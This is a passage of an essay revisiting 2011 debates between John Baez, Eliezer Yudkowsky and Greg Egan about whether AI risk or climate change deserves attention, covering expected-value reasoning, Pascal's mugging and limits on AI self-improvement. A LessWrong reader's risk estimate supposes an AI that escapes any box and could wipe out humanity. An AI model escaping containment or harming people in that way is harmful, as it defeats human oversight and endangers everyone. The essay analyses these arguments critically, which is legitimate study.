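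The LessWrong reader who posted a link to this essay thought that people who understood the case for Friendly AI and still worked on something else were rationalizing. Another suggested that they wanted to avoid embarrassment, since working on runaway AI makes you a weirdo, whereas working on the environment is normal. A third warned against assuming that people who disagree are rationalizing, since they may just estimate the probabilities differently.

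Baez's conversation with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, supports the third reader. According to notes from 28 March 2012 (GiveWell, 2012), he expected AI safety to be important in the future but considered climate change and resource shortage more pressing. He had seen no sign that strong AI was near, and he thought logic-based AI, like Hutter's AIXI, was unlikely to be the first kind anyone built. He was not persuaded that high stakes and a lack of funding were enough reason to give AI risk more money.

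Embarrassment doesn't seem to have kept Baez from working on AI. In the same conversation he complained that people underestimated nanotechnology because they dismissed it as "too far out there". He also favoured research that many environmentalists disliked: nuclear power, burying carbon dioxide from power plants, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by putting sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight). He thought these were probably the most neglected areas because they seemed "impure". Baez was applying Yudkowsky's test, whether few other people are working on a problem, to a different problem.

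Baez's case for geoengineering research is hard to reconcile with his view of AI. He expected public opinion to turn in favour of geoengineering as the climate got worse, and warned that the projects might not be safe if scientists had not done enough experiments by then. Someone worried about AI could also argue that the research has to come before the technology is urgent, because afterwards people will use it whether or not it is ready. So the environment being "more pressing" is a reason to leave AI for later only if one also believes that AI is far enough away, or that nobody can do useful work on it yet.

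Baez also told GiveWell that if he had $1,000 to give in the near future, he would look at Doctors Without Borders and GiveWell's own recommendations. He liked Doctors Without Borders partly because its reports seemed less "fluffy" than those of most charities. He could have donated to AI safety even if his skills didn't suit him to work on it, but he was inclined to give to something with visible results.

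### How the two choices turned out

Oil was one of Baez's two reasons for urgency. In *Energy, the Environment, and What We Can Do* (Baez, 2012), a talk he gave to Google that February, he named global warming and the decline of cheap oil as serious problems with fossil fuels, and said the second would not cancel out the first. He told GiveWell that the general consensus was that a serious oil shortage would come around 2030. He feared that countries would fight to keep up their standards of living instead of working together.

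It is not yet 2030, but the forecast looks wrong so far. American companies learned to extract oil from shale on a huge scale, and US crude production nearly doubled between 2012 and 2019. The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $50 by the following January. The Oil Drum, the blog Baez had recommended on the subject, stopped publishing in 2013. Wars and embargoes can still cause shortages, but the peak oil claim was that cheap oil itself was running out. Baez's concern about the climate was much better founded. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the Earth averaged more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialization.

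In 2012, Baez had two projects meant to get more brainpower working on real problems. One was to write clear online explanations of climate models, with interactive programs. The other was to recast applied problems in language that would appeal to pure mathematicians. His example was a parallel between quantum field theory and population biology, which few people knew about because few had studied both.

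The parallel works like this. Let ψₙ be the probability that a pond contains n fish, and combine these probabilities into a power series:

ψ(z) = ψ₀ + ψ₁z + ψ₂z² + …

Multiplying by z adds a fish to the pond, because it turns zⁿ into zⁿ⁺¹. Differentiating removes one, because it turns zⁿ into nzⁿ⁻¹, and the factor n counts the fish you could catch. The order matters. In a pond with three fish, you can add one and then catch one in four ways, but you can catch one and then add one in only three. The difference is always one, whatever the number of fish:

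d/dz(zψ) − z(dψ/dz) = ψ.

Physicists use the same rule for creating and destroying particles. Quantum theory uses amplitudes, which can be complex numbers, instead of the ordinary probabilities used for the pond, but many of the same techniques apply.

Baez later wrote a book on this with the physicist Jacob Biamonte. He also worked with Nathaniel Osgood, who models public health, and others on software that uses related mathematics to let people build epidemic models from smaller parts. The Azimuth Project had a more direct success in the winter of 2016–17, when volunteers copied US government climate data that they feared the incoming administration would delete. These are real achievements, but none seems to have made much difference to global warming.

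As early as December 2008, Baez wrote that mathematicians and physicists learn to value simple, elegant problems, and that the ecological crisis was "an incredible mess". In April 2013 he told an audience at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Canada, that politics and economics posed the biggest challenges. Baez (2013) said in *Energy and the Environment* that physicists could make the transition a bit easier. This is a modest claim from someone who had changed careers over the issue, and it supports Yudkowsky's doubt that the environment was the best use of Baez's talents. By the end of 2014 Baez was also doing pure mathematics again as a kind of hobby, often with Egan's help.

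Yudkowsky turned out to be much closer to the truth about the importance of AI, and Baez missed how soon it would come. That doesn't mean Baez should have joined the Singularity Institute. He was right that the first powerful AIs would not be logic-based. If he had joined Yudkowsky in 2011, he would probably have worked on Löb's theorem and agents that trust their successors, and his theorems would have been about a kind of machine that nobody has built. He could perhaps have done more good by talking about AI risk, since a respected mathematician who took it seriously in 2011 might have persuaded others to do the same. But he wanted his work to involve mathematics, so that was not the job on offer to him.

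AI safety has become a more crowded field since 2011. The leading AI companies employ safety researchers, and the British and American governments have set up institutes to test AI models. Suppose that ten thousand people work on AI safety and a million on the environment. By the rule that each doubling of the workforce brings equal progress, a newcomer would contribute 100 times as much progress to AI safety as to the environment, down from 100,000 times as much when AI safety had ten people. But researchers now have powerful AIs to experiment on, which nobody had in 2011. This makes the problem easier to attack, so it is quite possible for a newcomer to do more good now than Baez could have done then.

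### What Baez thinks of AI now

Baez still worries about AI, but mostly about the people who own it. Micah Zarin, who interviewed him, feared that AI would make a career in mathematics pointless. This surprised Baez so much that he concentrated on reassuring him. In Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), posted on 2 June, Baez regretted not mentioning that AI wastes a lot of energy, that companies hope to use it to lay people off, and that oligarchs use it to extract money from everyone. He was less afraid of AI being too good at things than of it being "too evil", and he thought the most likely cause would be whoever controls it, whether oligarchs, companies or governments.

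Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on AI's owners being malicious. A well-meaning company could give its AI the wrong goals and then be unable to correct them. Baez's "most likely" leaves room for this, but he is more concerned with who owns AI, and the two problems need different remedies. Taking AI away from oligarchs would do little good if nobody else knew how to control it either, and solving Yudkowsky's problem would give the oligarchs an AI that did exactly what they wanted. The complaint about energy also makes the choice between AI and the environment less clear-cut than it was in 2011, when AI used too little electricity to be a concern.

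Baez advised Zarin to use AI in his mathematics but to be very critical of its output. Baez, who wrote a famous index for scoring crackpots, warned that an "AI vortex" is turning many people into crackpots. He was impressed by how well large language models solve problems, which had become clear with the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But he had not seen them show much ability to invent new theories, and he thought it far from certain that AI would overtake humans in mathematics in Zarin's lifetime. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certified the proof. It is now hard to doubt that AI will overtake people at proving things, though inventing theories may be a different skill.

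He doesn't think this would make life pointless. He wrote that believing the meaning of life lies in our superiority is "a childish attitude". He also uses AI himself, and said in a discussion among Pasqualone, ww and Baez (2026) on a category theory forum that it lets him do things very different from what he does with people.

In September Baez (2026) quoted the mathematician Matilde Marcolli, who advises people to stop asking which famous conjectures to work on, now that an AI can settle them first, and to look for the mathematics that exists only inside them. Baez called this a healthy attitude. He said he had never tried to prove famous conjectures and preferred to keep thinking about interesting things that don't quite make sense until they do. He had told Yudkowsky much the same in Week 311, describing mathematics as a language for understanding the universe rather than a list of challenges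 for heroes.

This is a good way to enjoy mathematics, but Hamming and Yudkowsky wanted people to choose their work differently, as Baez was trying to do in 2010. The posts on Azimuth (2026) from July to October are mostly about mathematics and physics, including prime numbers, binomial coefficients and the symmetries of elementary particles, though one is about the Earth's mantle and another is about liverworts.

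## Can a small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe outweigh everything else?

Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 million. The gamble saves 100 lives on average, so if every life counts the same, it is a hundred times better than saving one for certain. Now suppose the true probability is a thousand times lower, one in a billion. The gamble then saves a tenth of a life on average, and saving the one person is the better choice. Few people have any feeling for the difference between a millionth and a billionth, yet the choice depends on it. If the gamble could save a trillion lives, it would be the better choice at either probability, so the same error would be easier to miss.

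Greg Egan thought that Yudkowsky's case for AI relied on a small chance of preventing a catastrophe outweighing everything else. In the comments on Azimuth, he accused Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of a strategy to "contrive probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjust the figures until their pet projects beat all others. He called their attempt to tell rational altruists what to do laughable, and thought it a shame that Baez had given it so much air time. Baez partly agreed, saying that multiplying a huge benefit by a minute probability was "a highly unstable way to make decisions".

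Others later made the same complaint. Bostrom had argued that the future could contain so many people that cutting the risk of extinction by a tiny fraction of a percent would do more good than preventing a billion murders. A critic quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied that the probabilities in such arguments are "literally just made up".

### Two probabilities

Yudkowsky replied to Egan that he didn't think "the odds of us being wiped out by badly done AI are small", and thought they were "easily larger than 10%". If someone could argue convincingly that they were under 1%, he would drop AI until everything more realistic had been dealt with. He would then turn to other neglected dangers, such as nanotechnology, rather than global warming. In a comment on *People neglect small probability events*, he wrote that he kept telling people at the Singularity Institute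 never to defend their work by saying that even a small probability is worth addressing, which sounded to him like something people say when their argument is weak.

So Yudkowsky did not think an AI catastrophe was immensely unlikely. But even if a catastrophe is likely, you may still be very unlikely to prevent it. Let c be the chance that AI will wipe us out if you do nothing, and d the chance that your work would prevent this if it was otherwise going to happen. The probability that you save the world is c × d. If c is 10% and d is one in a million, that probability is one in ten million. A diplomat trying to prevent a nuclear war is in the same position, since the war may be quite likely but she will probably not be the person who stops it.

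Egan's charge and Yudkowsky's reply were both about c. GiveWell was more worried about d when it interviewed the Institute. It accepted many of the Institute's controversial premises but was far from convinced that the Institute had the right team or approach. It also refused to accept an infinitesimal chance of success as enough reason to endorse the project. GiveWell called that reasoning a Pascal's mugging, after Yudkowsky's story of a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it.

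If c is high, the argument works without unimaginable numbers. About seven billion people were alive in 2011, so a one-in-ten-million chance of saving them all would save 700 lives on average, not counting future generations. GiveWell estimated in 2019 that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a young child's life for about every $3,700 it received. At that rate, giving it $200,000 over a career would save about 54 children. If c is 10%, work on AI would save more lives on average as long as d is above about one in 13 million. If a thousand researchers together had a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, their average d would be one in 100,000.

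This is the best version of Yudkowsky's case, but it needs an estimate of d, and his reply to Egan didn't offer one. For the Institute's early research, d may have been close to zero, or even negative if the work helped somebody build a dangerous AI sooner. In that case, the enormous stakes would be an equally strong reason not to do the research.

Egan doubted that money would make much difference either. A LessWrong reader asked him what he would do with $100,000 for charity, and posted the answer in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*. Egan would spend a week or two looking for a promising project in tropical medicine, and give the money to Doctors Without Borders if he found none. He did not believe that AI posed an "existential threat", and he expected $100,000 to have a negligible effect on the timing or size of its benefits.

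### Where the 10% came from

Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his figure. One reader of the LessWrong thread *What To Do* asked for a calculation that would support even 1%, and wished he had given a date. Another jokingly offered to bet against him at 1,000 to 1, since nobody could collect if AI wiped us out.

A third reader tried to estimate the chance of catastrophe from four claims: if civilization lasts long enough, somebody will write a self-modifying program as intelligent as a human; it will improve itself until we can't predict what it does; it will be able to escape from any box we put it in; and it could then wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to. This reader found it hard to see how anyone could rationally get a total below 12%. Four claims at 60% each do give 13%, but at 30% each they give 0.8%, which is below the level at which Yudkowsky said he would drop the subject. The claims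 also leave out how likely anyone is to build an AI that wants to wipe us out.

Someone else argued that a small chance every year builds up to near certainty, and someone pointed out in reply that a 1% annual risk comes to 63% over a century if the years are independent. But waiting doesn't remove doubt about whether a runaway AI is possible at all. Someone who gives that possibility a 5% chance should not put the total risk above 5%, however many years go by.

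Yudkowsky's confidence is not much evidence either. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, so his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. Its author later conceded that the post did not adequately support this conclusion.

Egan's position had the same weakness. In a later comment he said that Yudkowsky's arguments about AI were all appeals to intuition, "as indeed are the counter-arguments". If so, he had no better grounds for "immensely unlikely" than Yudkowsky had for 10%. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that treating the probability as zero can then be reasonable. This is a good answer to the mugger, but it doesn't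 help Egan, because someone who can't tell whether a risk is 1% or 20% has no reason to round it down to zero.

### Egan's threshold

Egan gave one argument for his intuition in an interview with the magazine *Aurealis*, excerpted in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He said that humans had already crossed a threshold that put them on an equal footing with any being capable of abstract reasoning. He was thinking of Turing completeness. Once a computer can perform a few basic operations, it can do any calculation that any other computer can, given the right program. If he was willing to swap floppy disks all day, Egan's 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could except respond to outside events in real time. He suspected that minds were similar, and that with enough patience and a very large notebook, we could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to tell us.

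A commenter, D, replied that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, but Rybka plays about 400 rating points better, so it should score about ten points out of every eleven against Chessmaster. Running on a computer that could in principle run Rybka doesn't make Chessmaster play any better.

Egan may well be right about what people could understand eventually, but he made an exception for understanding in real time, which matters a great deal if the aliens are hostile. If an AI thinks a million times faster than we do, as Yudkowsky thought possible, a human would need 114 years to follow an hour of its reasoning. One LessWrong reader pointed out that AIs could also copy themselves, coordinate better than people do, and match the best human in every field, without any superior kind of thinking. The Industrial Revolution changed growth rates enormously without any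 change in the human brain. Another reader raised the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs as a challenge to Egan's argument.

### Limits on self-improvement

A more technical objection was that an AI can't improve its software very far, because some problems are hard for any program. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. In 2011 most computer scientists believed, without a proof, that some problems in NP are not in P. The hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete, include versions of many practical tasks, such as planning the shortest route through a list of cities. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

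Faster computers help little with such problems. Suppose the best method takes 2ⁿ steps for n cities. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the method took n³ steps, the faster computer could handle 100 times as many cities as the slower one.

The LessWrong reader who raised the objection added that many everyday algorithms are already close to the best possible. To find the determinant of an n × n grid of numbers, a program must read all n² of them, and the best known method takes about n^2.4 steps. For a grid with 1,000 rows, a perfect algorithm would be only about 16 times faster, ignoring constant factors. So an AI would probably have to improve its hardware too, which would require chip factories and many cooperative people. The reader concluded that a sudden explosion was much less likely, but not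 impossible.

Others replied that an AI seldom needs the exact answer to the hardest version of a problem. The objector answered that even a good approximation is hard to find for some problems, but agreed that real cases tend to have regularities that make them easier. Protein folding turned out to be an example. The objector had expected it to slow down an AI trying to design a virus, since most models of folding are NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP). In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It had learned from known proteins and didn't need a method that works for every conceivable protein.

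The best reply was that people in 2011 could do many things that computers could not, so the programs for those skills had room to improve, however good the programs for determinants were. The same commenter noted that the field of AI was only about half a million hours old. At a million times human speed, and with enough hardware, all the thinking in its history would take half an hour. This assumes that the researchers' progress was limited by their own thinking and not by slow computers or experiments, which is doubtful because the field later advanced largely by using more computing power.

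One of the objector's examples was linear programming, which means finding the best value of some quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. The objector said that we had close to optimal algorithms for it, but admitted that the situation was complicated. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that an AI had found. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends on how many variables and constraints there are, but not on how many digits the numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts called finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization.

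This shows that an AI can find an important algorithm that experts had sought for decades, so it is risky to assume that old problems have no improvements left. It provides little evidence about an intelligence explosion. Linear programming has been known to be in P since 1979, so the result doesn't apply to NP-complete problems, and a better theoretical guarantee may not make programs run faster in practice. Even a much faster method would not by itself make an AI more intelligent.

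### Baez's sure thing

Baez had doubts about the whole gamble, including whether his own work would help. He wrote on LessWrong that he might prefer a high chance of a small good effect, such as teaching mathematics to university students, to a tiny chance of a very large one, such as preventing a hostile AI from taking over. He added that others might choose the opposite, and "Neither need be irrational".

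*People neglect small probability events* quotes Baez's argument that averages matter when you make the same small bet over and over, but that it may be wise to be risk-averse about a large bet you can't repeat, because you only live once. If he could, he would put the $100,000 into his retirement account. He thought the security would free him to do riskier but potentially very good things.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If you give to the second charity once, you will probably save nobody. If you give 500 times, and the chances are independent, the probability that you save nobody falls below 1%. The probability that nobody is saved is just as low if 500 people give once each. The people who need saving don't care whether the donations come from one person or 500, so Baez's argument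 works only if it matters to him that he personally made a difference. A LessWrong reader suggested that it did.

Another reader called his points about risk aversion confused, and cited a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent.
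- Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B.
- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles otherwise give you the same thing.

According to the theorem, such a person chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. They can still be risk-averse about money or lives, because the second million may be worth less to them than the first, but not about utility, which already includes their attitude to risk. This is true whether or not the bet can be repeated. The reader added that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility has circular preferences. That claim is too strong, because a person can violate independence without having circular preferences.

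Baez replied that a career choice doesn't meet the conditions. People make it once, from options they have no time to list, and they can't rank even the ones they know about. His critic answered that an option you have never heard of shouldn't affect your choice between two you know about, and asked how you can justify choosing A if you don't know how to rank A and B.

The first answer is right. The second is a fair question, but Baez could choose work whose results he could see and correct without claiming to know that it was better than the alternative. He didn't object to expected utility in general. In a later LessWrong discussion of a machine that may or may not return two coins for each one you insert, he recommended listing every strategy, computing its expected utility and choosing the best, which works for a game with known rules.

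Baez didn't need to get around the theorem, because it doesn't determine how much anyone has to value a vast outcome. Suppose no outcome is worth more than 100,000 times as much to him as saving one life. A one-in-a-million chance of the best possible future is then worth at most a tenth of a life, so he can take the sure thing and still meet all four conditions.

### Timid or reckless

Such a ceiling has strange consequences, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in a 2021 paper. Francis's *Summary* of it starts by supposing that you have a year to live. You can exchange the year for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise kills you at once. You can then exchange that ticket for one that raises the prize to 100 years and lowers the probability to 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worth making, since it multiplies the prize by ten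 and hardly changes the risk. But after 50,000 exchanges, your chance of survival is less than one in 10²¹.

Beckstead and Thomas call you timid if you stop at some point, however large the next prize, and reckless if you keep going. The only other option is to give up transitivity and say that each step is an improvement but all of them together are not.

Timidity looks sensible for your own life but less so when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose that one action has a 51% chance of saving a billion people, and another has a 50% chance of saving those billion and a trillion more. Someone with a low enough ceiling prefers the first. Now suppose that the billion live in a distant galaxy, and that in the 50% of cases where the second action works, a stranger there would save them whatever you do. You are then choosing between a 1% chance of saving a billion and a 50% chance of saving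 a trillion, and the second is obviously better. If the stranger decides not to help, even a timid chooser may prefer the second action. So for a timid chooser, the right choice on Earth would depend on what a stranger in another galaxy does.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson also argues that it is better to accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He adds that people who reject it may have to make judgements that they know they would give up if they learned more.

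But recklessness isn't a safe basis for AI research either. A reckless person prefers even the smallest chance of an infinite good to any finite good, and so would choose a religion that promises eternal bliss over a Friendly AI that promises a trillion happy lives. Yudkowsky was wise to avoid the argument from tiny probabilities, because it would also justify that choice.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that high risk can also reduce the value of the future we would be saving. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk r of extinction every century, and that each century it survives has value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. Removing the risk for this century alone raises that to five, and the gain is one century whatever r is. The gain can be astronomical only if we assume that the risk will fall and stay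 low. Yudkowsky had a reason to expect this, since a Friendly AI could protect us from later dangers, but that reason applies only if someone succeeds in building one.

### How much to give up

Egan was relieved that Baez showed no sign of giving up productive work for Friendly AI, or of selling a kidney to pay for other people's research. Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, took such demands seriously. He found the arguments for Friendly AI "water-tight" compared with the alternatives, though he wondered whether logical validity was enough without evidence. But he couldn't accept the consequences, which he felt required him to give up everything that didn't contribute to the research or earn money for it. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who had been reading *Lolita* on a plane beside his son and realized how much he needed such pleasures. Hanson suspected that if one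 of his opinions threatened them, he would subconsciously find a way to see the other side.

Carl Shulman replied that this was a separate issue. He said that anyone who could save thousands of lives by donating to public health in poor countries faces the same problem, though the stakes are higher with AI. Most members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, still read books and spend time with their families. He advised Kruel to find a compromise between his conflicting desires and do both things well.

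Shulman was right that a demanding conclusion can still be true. His deal is also a sensible way to live, but it doesn't follow from maximizing expected utility when the sum includes a trillion future lives, because another hour of work would nearly always count for more than an hour with a novel. Kruel complained that there would always be another singularity, with the promise of more sweets for those who work now, and asked when he would get to eat any. Another reader answered that sleep and sweets keep people going, that people work better when they are happy, and that such pleasures were the reason for wanting to save the world.
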